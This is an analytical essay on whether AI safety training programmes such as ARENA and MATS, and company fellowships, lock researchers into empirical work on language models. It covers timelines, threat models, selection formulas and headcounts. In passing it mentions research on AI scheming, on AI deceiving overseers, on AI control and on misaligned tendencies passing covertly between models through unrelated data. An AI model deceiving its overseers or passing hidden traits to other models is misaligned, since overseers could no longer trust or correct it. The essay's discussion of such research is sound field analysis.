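# Skill and Career Lock-in from Training AI Safety Researchers for One Scenario

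## The worry about lock-in, stated as an argument

Technical AI safety research looks for engineering and mathematical ways to stop advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Much of it deals with misalignment, where an AI system acts on aims that its developers did not want it to have. The field is young, and only around 300 people worked on it in 2022, according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The work ranges from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers run experiments on existing AI models. Their work includes interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do) and trials of methods for overseeing models. Theoretical researchers reason about systems that nobody has built yet, often by proving theorems. There are fewer theoretical jobs, and researchers across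 the field disagree strongly about what could work.

Most newcomers now train for empirical work, particularly experiments on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This training is sensible if powerful AI comes soon and resembles those models. But if it comes late, or the danger takes another form, the field could end up with many people who have the wrong skills and are slow to learn others.

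### Timelines and threat models

In this field, a timeline is a person's estimate of how soon AI able to transform the world, or to do most research, will exist. People often give it as a median, the date by which they think such AI is as likely as not to exist. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put his median for an "automated coder" at mid 2028. An AI company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Three months earlier, his median was late 2029. The group's next update shortened its forecasts again slightly.

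A threat model describes which AI systems would cause a catastrophe, by what steps, and what could stop them. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, splits it into two parts. A development model describes how people come to build powerful AI, for instance by gradient descent, the standard method of gradually adjusting a model to reduce its errors on training data. A risk model describes how that AI then leads to disaster. Shah wants both because a solution proposed without a development model may not apply to any real system, and solutions are hard to find without a risk model. A researcher's skills depend on both models in the same way.

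In the dominant scenario, the one that most current training suits, powerful AI arrives soon, resembles today's language models, and is dangerous mainly because it is misaligned.

### One physicist's way in

A hypothetical particle physicist is near the end of a postdoc in early 2026. She has read about AI risk and wants to work on it. The programmes and dates in this example are real.

In late May she goes to London for ARENA, a five-week bootcamp whose summer 2026 cohort included people from particle physics. She reviews the basics of neural networks in the first week. In the second she studies transformers, the design behind language models, and practises interpretability. The third week covers reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, and the fourth covers evaluations. In the last week she builds a small project and hears careers talks from staff at MATS, a research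 fellowship, and Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models.

So she applies to MATS, which accepts technical people with no background in machine learning if they reason well. She works with a mentor for twelve weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks, including theory and strategy. She picks the empirical track because it fits what she has just learned and has by far the most mentors. Like most fellows who ask for a further six to twelve months, she gets it. When the extension ends, between October 2027 and April 2028, she looks for a permanent job. ARENA lists METR, which measures what AI models can do, and the UK's AI Security Institute among the places its alumni have gone.

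By then almost two years may have passed since the bootcamp. She writes experimental code quickly, has a feel for which experiments work on current models, and has a paper or two and a mentor who will vouch for her. She has lost touch with her physics contacts and is out of practice with some of her mathematics. Suppose it becomes clear around 2030 that the useful work is in a different area. She might be able to move into it, since she has already changed fields once, and 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative subjects in less than a year.

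### What lock-in is, and two things it is not

Lock-in is a state in which changing direction costs so much that people or organisations stay where they are after the reasons for being there have weakened. A little notation makes this exact. Let S be the value of the work the physicist would do if she stayed put after conditions changed. Let M be the value of the best other work, once she had learned to do it, and C the cost of getting there: retraining, slow first years, contacts to make all over again. She is locked in when

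0 < M − S < C

Say S is 60 and M is 100. If C is 20, she moves and comes out 20 ahead. If C is 50, she stays, doing work worth 60 while work worth 100 goes undone. If M is lower than S, she is not locked in, however long she stays, because her current work is worth more. Her decision depends on what she herself would lose by moving (salary, standing, perhaps a visa), while most of the benefit would go to other people, so she may well stay when the field as a whole would gain from her leaving.

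Economists call this path dependence. Puffert's *Path Dependence* lists three conditions for it, drawn from Paul David's work: the parts of a system have to fit one another, a technique becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and investments, including those in people's knowledge, are hard to reverse. David's best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard. On his account, typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could find typists for them, and new typists learned QWERTY because the offices had the machines. The same could happen in AI safety, with bootcamps in place of the typing schools and AI companies in place of the offices.

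Lock-in can happen even when everyone chooses sensibly. In a model by W. Brian Arthur that Puffert reproduces, technique A is worth 10 to the first person to choose and technique B is worth 4, so that person picks A. A's value rises by 1 for every ten people who adopt it. B's would rise by 3, but nobody picks B, so it stays at 4. After ninety people have chosen A, it is worth 19 to the next person, whereas B would be worth 31 if those ninety had chosen it instead.

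Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, think economists have made too much of such stories, and their objection helps to pin down what the worry about AI safety has to claim. They separate three cases. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, people come to regret the choice, but they could not have known better when they made it, and changing now costs too much. Only in the third was there a better and feasible alternative that people could have recognised, and that they failed to take. They doubt that this happens often, because people who can see a better path have reasons to steer towards it. The supplier of technique B, for one, could sell below cost until enough people had adopted it. (A funder of training programmes could do much the same for a neglected kind of research.)

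In AI safety, the first case is that experiments on language models are the best thing to learn whatever happens. The second is that learning them turns out to be a bad choice for reasons nobody could have weighed in advance. Neither case is a reason to spend money differently today. An argument for doing so has to be of the third kind. It has to show that the field is passing up a better arrangement, given what people know now, including what they know about their own uncertainty.

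Concentration, the complaint that many people do similar work, is different from lock-in, because those people may still be able to switch. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, safety research is clustered in a few small areas, with mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's inner workings) as one recent favourite. The same article mentions that Google DeepMind had just pulled back from some of its work in that area. If the researchers concerned were doing good work on something else a few months later, that cluster was concentrated without being locked in. A field could also have researchers in ten specialisms, all unable to leave their own, and still cope with a surprise because somebody was already working in the relevant specialism.

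Crowding means that each extra person adds less than the one before. The fortieth team to test the same models for the same kind of deception will probably learn less than the fourth did. This would be a reason to send the next newcomer elsewhere even if everybody were certain about the future, whereas lock-in causes harm only after something has changed.

### The argument in five premises

With those distinctions in place, the worry comes to this:

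1. Training and hiring concentrate on experiments with current language models.
2. That emphasis rests on the dominant scenario.
3. The skills lose much of their value outside that scenario.
4. Moving people to other work is slow and costly.
5. The scenario is uncertain enough to matter.

Therefore the field should pay now for a more varied skill base.

Testing Premise 1 is mostly a matter of counting the right things. Clay (2025), in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, found more than twenty full-time fellowships, three of them for people who did not want to become researchers. The premise depends on a narrower fact, that the research itself focuses mainly on experiments with language models.

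Premise 2 is a claim about causes, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of the reasoning it describes in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Describing Google DeepMind's approach, they say it is plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They therefore want safety measures that a developer could put in place quickly at any time, and they focus on those that fit the current way of building models. They grant that other approaches might give more robust and general guarantees, but it is unclear whether these would be ready in time. However, different beliefs could lead to the same work. Someone who expects powerful AI to take thirty years might still choose experiments because they show quickly when an idea is wrong, and if most people in the field think like that, premise 2 fails.

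Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Premise 3 is about how well skills transfer, such as how much two years of running evaluations would help someone who now had to design a treaty inspection scheme. Premise 4 is about everything else that affects whether a person can move to new work, including time, mentors, money and willingness. A researcher whose skills transfer perfectly might still be stuck because nobody is hiring. The move might also be quick even if the old skills are useless, because the new job takes only three months to learn.

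Whether we are "uncertain enough" for premise 5 depends on how much value we would give up today to keep the field more varied. If the scenario has a one in ten chance of failing, and a more varied field would then save 30 units of value, the variety is worth up to 3 units today. This is option value, the value of being able to choose later, once more is known. Someone can therefore be 90% sure of the dominant scenario and still accept the conclusion, or be only 60% sure and reject it because variety would mean giving up too much.

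The argument as written needs all five premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about a third. They are probably not independent, since skills that carry over well also make it easier to move to other work. Each premise is also a matter of degree, so one that holds strongly can make up for another that holds weakly. Even if the argument fails, its conclusion could be right, because crowding alone might justify a more varied field.

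### Three surprises

"Outside the dominant scenario" covers several different situations, and they do not threaten the same skills.

Timelines might lengthen, although the news in late 2026 points the other way. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as next year. Still, a forecast that moves by more than a year in a single quarter can move back. If timelines did lengthen, slow work such as mathematical theory would have time to produce results, and the physicist would have spent her early career learning the quirks of models that nobody uses any more.

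The threat model might also change, in either of Shah's two parts. Developers might build powerful AI in a way that today's interpretability tools do not fit. Or the systems might be built as expected, but the main danger might not be misalignment. Shah and colleagues also list misuse by people who intend harm, mistakes in which an AI system causes harm unknowingly, and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. They leave structural risks out of their plan because these often need new norms or institutions designed case by case, though they expect much of their technical work to help there too. A physicist who can examine one model very closely is clearly useful in a plan against misalignment, but it is harder to see how she would help if the main danger were a race between governments.

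The third surprise is that AI takes over the experimental work. This can happen even if the dominant scenario is entirely correct. AI could arrive soon, as a misaligned language model, and also write and run the experiments that the physicist trained to run. Shah and colleagues allow that AI may take on more of the tasks of safety research if progress speeds up. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder is mid 2028, within months of the end of the physicist's fellowship. This surprise is more likely if timelines are short and comes later if they are long, so preparing for one surprise can be poor preparation for another. Training more theorists looks like a good hedge if AI is slow to arrive, but a much weaker one if AI can soon prove the theorems too.

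## What training programmes and employers ask of new researchers

Premise 1, that training and hiring concentrate on experiments with current language models, is the easiest of the five to check. Programmes publish what they teach, and some also publish who they admit and where those people go next.

### Five weeks at ARENA

ARENA's summer 2026 course, its eighth, had 571 applicants, up from about 370 for the previous one, and 26 people finished. They rated their own skill in each subject before and after the course, and guessed how long the same material would have taken them to learn on their own.

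| Week | What participants did | Average self-rating out of 10, before and after | Weeks needed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neural network basics, including building GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch | 5.7, then 8.0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | Built transformers and traced which parts of a model produce a given behaviour | 3.7, then 6.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | Reinforcement learning, including the kind that trains chatbots on human feedback | 3.0, then 6.0 | 3.3 |
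| 4 | Wrote tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, built AI agents, practised AI control (keeping a model's work safe even if the model is misaligned) | 3.7, then 7.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | A project of their own, and careers advice | | |

Every taught week of ARENA's course is practical work on neural networks, mostly language models, and no week is devoted to theory, strategy or policy. When ARENA asked what else it should cover, the most common requests were for more work of the same kind: working with coding agents, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), more AI control, and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer easily check). One participant wondered whether interpretability still deserved so much time now that companies' priorities were shifting. ARENA expects to keep rewriting the course because techniques in this field can go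 out of date within months.

Self-ratings measure confidence as much as ability, so the gains deserve some caution. The last column matters more for lock-in, and its figures add up to 9.6 weeks. Someone who finishes ARENA has therefore learned what she could have taught herself in a little over two months, given enough discipline, and would lose little of her training by changing fields. If she finds it hard to switch later, the cause is probably what she does after the programme.

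The participants were also more varied than the syllabus. Twelve of the 26 had doctorates or were working towards them, and the group's expertise ranged from epidemiology and neuroscience to particle physics. Eight already worked in AI safety or had come from another fellowship. Only one came from a software engineering job, whereas earlier courses had leaned towards mid-career engineers. An epidemiologist who learns to write evaluations keeps their earlier expertise at least for a few years, so a field that teaches everyone the same new skill may still have a range of older ones to fall back on.

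At the end of the ARENA course, six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up. All six had received their offers before the course began, so the offers weren't a result of it. Six more were in hiring processes, two of which came about because the participants had spent five weeks in an office among safety researchers. Eight were applying for jobs, five planned to, and one was heading for work that combines AI safety with biosecurity.

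ARENA may do more to help people decide on a career direction than to place them in jobs. Average confidence that AI safety was the right field rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, and 18 of the 26 respondents said their career goals had shifted at least partly.

### Fellowships at the AI companies

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has run a fellowship since early 2025, and more than 200 people have been through it. Fellows spend four months on empirical questions that fit the company's research priorities. Anthropic's researchers pitch projects, and the fellows choose among them and work out the details with a mentor. Fellows aim to produce a paper or some other public result, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship.

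In one project typical of the work, fellows had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model developed the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misaligned tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after careful filtering, but only when both had the same base model. The project needed people who could train and test models quickly. Its result matters most if future systems learn from one another's output in roughly the way present ones do, which is one of the assumptions of the dominant scenario.

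Anthropic's fellowship does not require a doctorate, publications or earlier experience of machine learning, and successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Its topics have widened to include computer security and model welfare, but its method has stayed the same. More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to full-time safety work at Anthropic, and many others found safety jobs elsewhere, so the fellowship is in effect a long job interview for many of them.

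OpenAI (2026) announced its own pilot in April, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. The company is "especially interested" in "empirically grounded" work and expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. Its priorities extend well beyond misalignment to include ethics, privacy and severe misuse, and it invites social scientists to apply. Someone who studies how criminals use chatbots would fit in easily. A mathematician could presumably submit a theorem about idealised agents as a paper, but little in the announcement encourages that kind of work.

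Companies that build language models would naturally run fellowships on them or on something similar, since they have the models and the people who know how to experiment on them. A programme that recruits its mentors more widely gives better evidence about the field as a whole.

### The seven tracks at MATS

MATS is a nonprofit whose mentors come from AI companies, universities, government institutes and small research groups. It lists 62 streams for the cohort that starts in January 2027. Each stream consists of one or more mentors with a research agenda, and can belong to several tracks.

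| Track | Streams | Of which also in the Empirical track |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 37 | |
| Policy and Governance | 12 | 0 |
| Biosecurity | 9 | 7 |
| Founding and Field-Building | 7 | 1 |
| Strategy and Forecasting | 7 | 0 |
| Theory | 6 | 4 |
| Systems Security | 4 | 1 |

The Empirical track has 37 of the 62 MATS streams, or 60%. Thirteen of those also belong to another track, which leaves 24 that are only empirical, or 39% of the total.

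MATS calls its Empirical track "the most common entry point into technical AI safety research" and defines it by method. Applicants must be able to design and run experiments on language models or similar systems and respond quickly to the results. Their formal education matters less than it does elsewhere in the programme.

The Theory track is based on the opposite view, that experiments alone may not solve the hardest problems. For this track, MATS looks for people with serious mathematical training from fields such as theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory, and it expects many of them to keep refining their results after the fellowship ends. The physicist might have suited this track well when she finished her postdoc. But four of its six streams are also listed as empirical. The other two are the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that looks for mathematical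 explanations of how neural networks behave, and a stream led by the researcher Richard Ngo.

Streams vary in size, so the share of streams in a field may not match its share of fellows. The Anthropic stream is a coalition of mentors who share one application process, while other streams have a single mentor. In winter 2024–25, MATS had five tracks, and governance had 16% of the mentors but 10% of the fellows. The three tracks that relied mostly on experiments (oversight and control, evaluations, and interpretability) had 68% of the mentors (26 of 38) and 77% of the fellows (59 of 77). If empirical streams still take more people each, the share of fellows who run experiments in 2027 will be higher than the share of streams that do.

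Still, MATS has become broader. Its early 2024 cohort had 63 fellows and 20 mentors working on interpretability, evaluations, scalable oversight and control. Interpretability made up 44% of the research. MATS added tracks in Biosecurity and in Founding and Field-Building only in autumn 2026, according to its *Autumn 2026*. In the winter 2027 cohort, 20 of the 62 streams, about a third, are in Policy, Strategy or Founding. That is twice the share of mentors who worked on governance two years earlier.

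Theory has not been part of this expansion. The old "agency" track included agent foundations (the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions), research on how AI systems might cooperate, and research on how they might learn human values. That track had 6 of 38 mentors, and the Theory track now has 6 of 62 streams. The two labels don't cover quite the same work. For example, MATS now lists Team Shard under Empirical, though it once counted that kind of research as agency. Cohorts have also grown. MATS's *Summer 2026* puts that season's cohort at 120 fellows, and MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, so the number of theorists could be rising even if their share is shrinking. But MATS has broadened mainly into policy, biology and building organisations.

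How MATS picks people for the Empirical track matters too. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and roughly 120 received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data. A companion piece, *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, gives the formula for scoring empirical applicants:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

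Technical execution is half machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so mathematics makes up only 7% of the total. MATS also multiplies the research score by 0.85 if an applicant's experience is adjacent to the streams she has chosen, and by 0.60 if it is distant. Suppose the physicist gets 80 out of 100 on every component before this adjustment. Her total would be 80 if she had done directly relevant research, 64 if she had done only physics, and 74 if ARENA and its small project moved her from "distant" to "adjacent". Those extra ten points could matter a good deal, because only the top 600 or so applicants went on to the final stage.

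Individual streams then selected applicants by different criteria. Mathematical skill best predicted which applicants the interpretability streams ranked, though this estimate is rough because they ranked only 41 of their 604 applicants. Streams on control and oversight put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. The "empirical" track therefore includes people with rather different strengths, which should make the field a little easier to redirect than the track's size suggests.

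### What employers told MATS

MATS has twice asked employers what kind of researchers they want. In winter and spring 2024, yams (a pen name), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 anonymous senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists and policy experts for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. Each interview lasted between half an hour and two hours. They published the common view as they understood it, without counting how many people gave each answer.

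They sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to guide the next experiment. Connectors link experiments to theory and start new research directions. Most connectors can also run experiments, so they are not the same as theorists. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are best at managing people and projects.

Demand for iterators was strong nearly everywhere. Safety teams at the large AI companies had a backlog of experiments they wanted people to run. Organisations with fewer than ten staff usually existed to pursue one founder's idea and had little need for another person with ideas. Groups of ten to thirty had begun to need managers, so they wanted amplifiers first and iterators second. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals within a few established directions. Academics also wanted iterators most, but they valued connectors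 more than the companies did, partly because the transformer is only one of several designs they study. In a later discussion of the results, yams described a typical request as 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors.

Prospects were even worse for theorists. In a footnote, yams and colleagues added that they saw few opportunities for "non-prosaic" theoretical research, meaning research that does not assume developers will build powerful AI with something like today's methods. This is close to premise 1's claim about hiring, and it comes from an organisation whose business is placing people in jobs. However, the study set out to describe technical safety as it was then defined in the job market, so it was unlikely to find much demand for anything else.

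MATS decided to weight its selection towards iterators because they are easier to recognise, train and place than connectors. Connectors need long periods of reading and argument with other researchers, and may produce little visible work during that time. Even experienced people struggle to identify a good connector in advance.

Iterators may be somewhat harder to recognise than they seem. yams and colleagues thought that if two applicants had the same score on CodeSignal, a programming test, the faster one was the stronger iterator. *MATS fellow selection* reports that in three MATS cohorts, CodeSignal scores predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated fellows' work. The correlation was low partly because the people who got in had mostly done well on the test, so their scores varied little. Still, MATS was choosing iterators partly because it could measure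 them, and at least one of the measures was poor.

At the end of 2025, MATS did another 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. It chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and presents the findings as a synthesis of impressions. Technical employers still strongly preferred iterators, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the everyday experimental work. In 2024, predictions about future needs had shown no consistent trend.

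If these employers are right, they will start looking for a different kind of researcher about two years from late 2025. The physicist will finish learning to be an iterator at around the same time, when her fellowship extension ends in late 2027.

The employers' forecast may be wrong. MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, and employers risk nothing by making a forecast in an interview. Their behaviour is better evidence, and they were still hiring iterators. Anyone who expects to need connectors in two years, and knows that connectors take years to develop, ought to be developing some already. Perhaps these employers don't fully believe their own forecast, or perhaps each hopes that somebody else will pay for the training. The second possibility is the kind of avoidable failure that the lock-in argument depends on.

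According to MATS, organisations are short of senior people who can supervise others, so they hire only those who need little supervision. They rely heavily on references from colleagues whose judgement they know, and trust these more than credentials, interviews or publications. Such an employer may recognise that the field needs more connectors but still be unable to hire someone who will produce little for three years.

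### How today's vacancies shape the next generation of mentors

Fellowships have a lot of influence because employers want to hire people whom a trusted researcher has watched at work, and this happens during a fellowship. MATS selects fellows partly according to what employers need, employers hire them, and some return as mentors and choose new fellows. By 2025, MATS had trained more than 450 researchers, over 200 of whom worked at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and Apollo Research. Several of these organisations also supply MATS with mentors.

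MATS describes its selection process as a "chain of trust". For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors wanted a total of 223 fellows, but MATS had room for about 80. Twelve advisers from the field rated the mentors. Most advisers worked in several areas. Six did some work on control or red-teaming, six on interpretability and one on agent foundations. MATS accepted mentors with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, and some with lower ratings. The mentors chose the fellows, many of whom then chose their own projects.

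Marius Hobbhahn has had a role at nearly every stage of this chain. He is a MATS alumnus, the chief executive of Apollo Research and a listed MATS mentor. He was one of the twelve advisers in 2024, and he gave two talks at ARENA 8.0, one of them about careers. Apollo has two streams in the winter 2027 cohort, both in the Empirical track. This arrangement resembles David's story of the typing schools and the offices. It is not sinister, since most crafts train people in much the same way, and someone who studies scheming professionally is a good judge of who else could do so.

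The 2024 figures do not show popular subjects becoming more popular with each round, as they would if the loop were very strong. Interpretability had the most applicants to mentor at MATS, but only 7 of 24 were accepted, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control and 6 of 15 in agency. MATS also accepted some mentors with ratings between 5 and 7 specifically to broaden the research, and in neglected areas it paid special attention to advisers who knew the subject. The people who run the loop can therefore work against it, and to some extent they do.

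Surveys of employers are less informative about organisations that don't exist yet. A commenter on the study by yams and colleagues pointed out that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A group of eight people built around one founder's idea might advertise for three iterators and no connectors, but without the founder there would have been no group and no vacancies. A survey of vacancies can't show this. The reply was that the study deliberately covers little of what new organisations would need, because that depends on wider questions of strategy.

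MATS reports that 10% of its 631 alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. In yams's example, employers wanted one or two connectors for every 60 other hires, or about 2% to 3%. The two figures do not measure the same thing, since many co-founders are probably iterators or amplifiers by temperament. Still, the gap suggests that vacancies are a poor guide to how many people with their own ideas the field can use.

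It is harder to say how far the interviews understate the need for connectors. Several interviewees in 2024 were unimpressed by newcomers with big ideas, and MATS was already getting more aspiring connectors than anyone wanted to hire. The field may lack connectors good enough to build something around, and nobody knows how to train many of them. The Founding track and the new MATS Residency, which supports a researcher's own agenda for 6 to 24 months, are both attempts to help.

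### Counting the whole field

Training programmes show who is entering the field. The most useful source on people already working in it is a September 2025 count of AI safety organisations, which puts the technical side of the field at about 620 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee.

Very few of them are theorists. Five active groups work mainly on agent foundations, other theory or provably safe AI: Dovetail Research with 5 FTEs, the Alignment Research Center with 4, CORAL with 2, and Orthogonal and the UK research agency ARIA with 1 each. Together they have 13 FTEs, or 2% of the total. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute once had about 10 more people on agent foundations, but it stopped that work in 2024 and turned to advocacy. A broader count of work outside the mainstream, which adds groups that study interactions between AI systems,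 human values, brain-like AI or ideas from other disciplines, comes to 38 FTEs, or 6%. By comparison, groups that work mainly on interpretability have 122 FTEs, and evaluation groups have 100.

The count covers only people at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it leaves out many academics who do similar work under another name. It also misses a number of Chinese groups. The headcounts are estimates based largely on organisations' websites. The count lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, at 10 FTEs, but a researcher there puts the figure at about 18. Apart Research appears twice. Each organisation gets a single label, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, and a theorist in a mixed team may not be counted as a theorist.

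These errors would have to fall very unevenly across research areas to change the overall result. Even if the count missed only theorists, it would need to have missed about 55 of them, more than four times as many as it found, for theory to make up 10% of the technical field.

A bigger qualification is that premise 1 describes technical AI safety much better than AI safety as a whole. The same count includes nearly 490 FTEs in governance, policy, forecasting and advocacy. The non-technical side has grown roughly fivefold since 2022, while the technical side has doubled. Some of the recent figures are too high. For example, a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the governance of transformative AI. Even so, if the main danger turned out to be a race between governments, the field would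 not have to start from nothing.

Published papers show a similar pattern in technical work. One project used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026, except for NeurIPS 2026, which came too late to include. It classified 2,328 of them as AI safety. Interpretability was the largest of 17 categories, with 657 papers (28%), followed by alignment training (training models to behave as intended), with 457. Agent foundations had 27, or just over 1%, and strategy and forecasting had 8.

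This is weaker evidence about theory than it looks, because machine-learning conferences mostly publish experiments, and people who prove theorems about agents often publish elsewhere. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. AI control has several streams at MATS and a place on ARENA's syllabus, yet the count includes only 9 papers on it in eight years. If the count can miss most of the work on a popular empirical subject, it can also miss theory. The boundaries between categories are also fuzzy, because the model was given only titles and abstracts.

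Surprisingly, few of these papers now have a link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with full text available did, or 16%. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links, but the share would still be below a fifth after correcting for that. The dedicated organisations publish more each year, but researchers outside them have increased their output much faster.

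The project did not try to score relevance, so some of these papers may have little to do with catastrophic risk. But if even half of them are relevant, fellowships cannot be the only reason the field concentrates on experiments. Many of the researchers who wrote them probably learned to experiment on language models because that is how most machine-learning research now works. If a funder had MATS admit more theorists next year, it would change little for researchers who have never applied to MATS or needed its funders' money.

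## How far the emphasis depends on short timelines

Many machine-learning researchers who publish on safety without any link to a safety organisation probably have no firm view on when powerful AI will arrive, yet they still experiment on language models. This seems to weaken premise 2, which says that the field's emphasis rests on the dominant scenario, and especially on powerful AI coming soon. One way to see how much the emphasis depends on timelines is to set out the case for it that uses them, then see what remains without them.

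### The argument from lack of time

1. Powerful AI will probably arrive within a few years.
2. That is too soon for developers to replace the current way of building AI, so the dangerous systems will resemble today's language models.
3. Experiments on today's models therefore teach us something about the dangerous ones.
4. Theory takes a long time to become useful, and so does training a theorist, so neither would be ready.
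5. A newcomer should therefore learn to run experiments.

Google DeepMind's safety plan reasons in roughly this way when it prefers measures that a developer could put in place at short notice.

Step 4 depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. Suppose an experimenter becomes useful one year after starting to train and a theorist after four, and both stop being useful once powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in six years, the experimenter has five useful years and the theorist two, so the theorist must do 2.5 times as much good per year to be worth training instead. If it arrives in ten years, the figure is 1.5, and if it takes thirty, about 1.1. If it arrives in three, the theorist won't have become useful in time.

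Uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive strengthens the case for training theorists. If there is an 80% chance that it arrives in three years and a 20% chance that it arrives in thirty, an experimenter can expect 7.4 useful years and a theorist 5.2, so a theorist's year of work need only be 1.4 times as valuable as an experimenter's for the two to contribute equally. But this calculation overstates the case for theory, because a year of work just before powerful AI arrives may matter far more than a year in the 2040s, and if it became clear that there were thirty years left, the field could start training theorists then.

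Step 2 is weaker than it looks, because a lot can change in a short time if research speeds up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's recent progress at about twice its earlier rate. At that rate, one year brings as much change as two did before. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks it is much more likely than he did before that AI will soon do all the work of AI research. He thinks it is only moderately more likely that progress would then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, since a shortage of computing power could still slow it.

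If both happen, AI systems may design several generations of their successors within months. The systems that matter, even if they arrive in 2028, could then be quite unlike the models ARENA's participants analyze. So step 2 works best for fairly short timelines, and less well for the very shortest.

### Reasons that hold on any timeline

Experiments give quick feedback, which is useful whether powerful AI is three years away or thirty. Other people can also rerun them. A proof is even easier to check, but it doesn't show whether its definitions describe a real AI system, and theorists can disagree about that for years.

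Language models are also the most capable AI systems there are. Studying how an AI system might deceive its overseers requires a system that is able to deceive, and even a field with plenty of time would have to study the systems available at the time.

Other reasons have more to do with convenience. A mentor can tell from a fellow's weekly graphs whether she is stuck, but can't easily tell whether a theorist who has written nothing for a month is stuck or about to have a good idea. Employers also want iterators, so a fellow who learns to run experiments has a better chance of getting a job.

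If timelines lengthened, fast feedback and capable models would still be good reasons to do the research. Easy supervision and plentiful jobs would keep people in it whether or not there were good reasons to do it, which would be lock-in. So the emphasis doesn't depend only on short timelines, but this is only partly reassuring.

MATS offers a small test of how closely training follows the forecasts. During 2026, many forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier, and MATS broadened. If short timelines were the main reason for its emphasis on experiments, one would expect the programme to have narrowed. But the areas it added can all produce useful results within a few years, and theory was not among them, so the additions are still roughly what someone expecting short timelines would choose.

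### What a field with thirty years would keep

Suppose everyone in AI safety learned tomorrow that powerful AI was thirty years away. What would ARENA still teach?

Most of the first three weeks would probably still be useful. Researchers would still need to understand neural networks, and reinforcement learning has uses beyond chatbots. They would also want to know how to look inside a model and how to design a test that measures what it is meant to. The details of particular models would be worth much less, since how a 2026 model responds to a certain prompt will matter little in 2050. But ARENA already expects to keep replacing such material.

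AI control would probably become a smaller part of training if timelines were longer. It is most urgent when developers are about to hand important jobs to models that might be misaligned. Companies already give their models real work, so the subject wouldn't disappear, but there would be less reason to teach it to everyone.

The length and mix of training would change most. The physicist's bootcamp and basic fellowship together take 17 weeks. A field with thirty years could put her through a second doctorate and still get about 25 years of work from her, but if it had only six years, the doctorate would take nearly all of them. Selectors might give mathematics more than its current 7% of the score in MATS's empirical formula. Fellows could also work on questions that take longer than four months to yield a paper, and employers might be more willing to take on a connector who needed several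 years of reading first.

Another researcher might divide the syllabus differently, especially one who doubts that neural networks will last thirty years. On the division used here, though, premise 2 is about half right. Short timelines explain why the field trains people so quickly and trains so few theorists better than they explain what it teaches everyone else.

### The charge that researchers choose easy problems

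Some critics think the emphasis has little to do with timelines. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares most safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

His explanation is mainly selection. In his example, Alice and Bob are new to the field. Alice spends a few months working on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows even when its outputs are misleading. She comes to understand why this is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue and a person judges between them. He gets some small, visible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. When this happens many times, most of the field ends up on problems where people can make visible progress, whether or not those problems matter.

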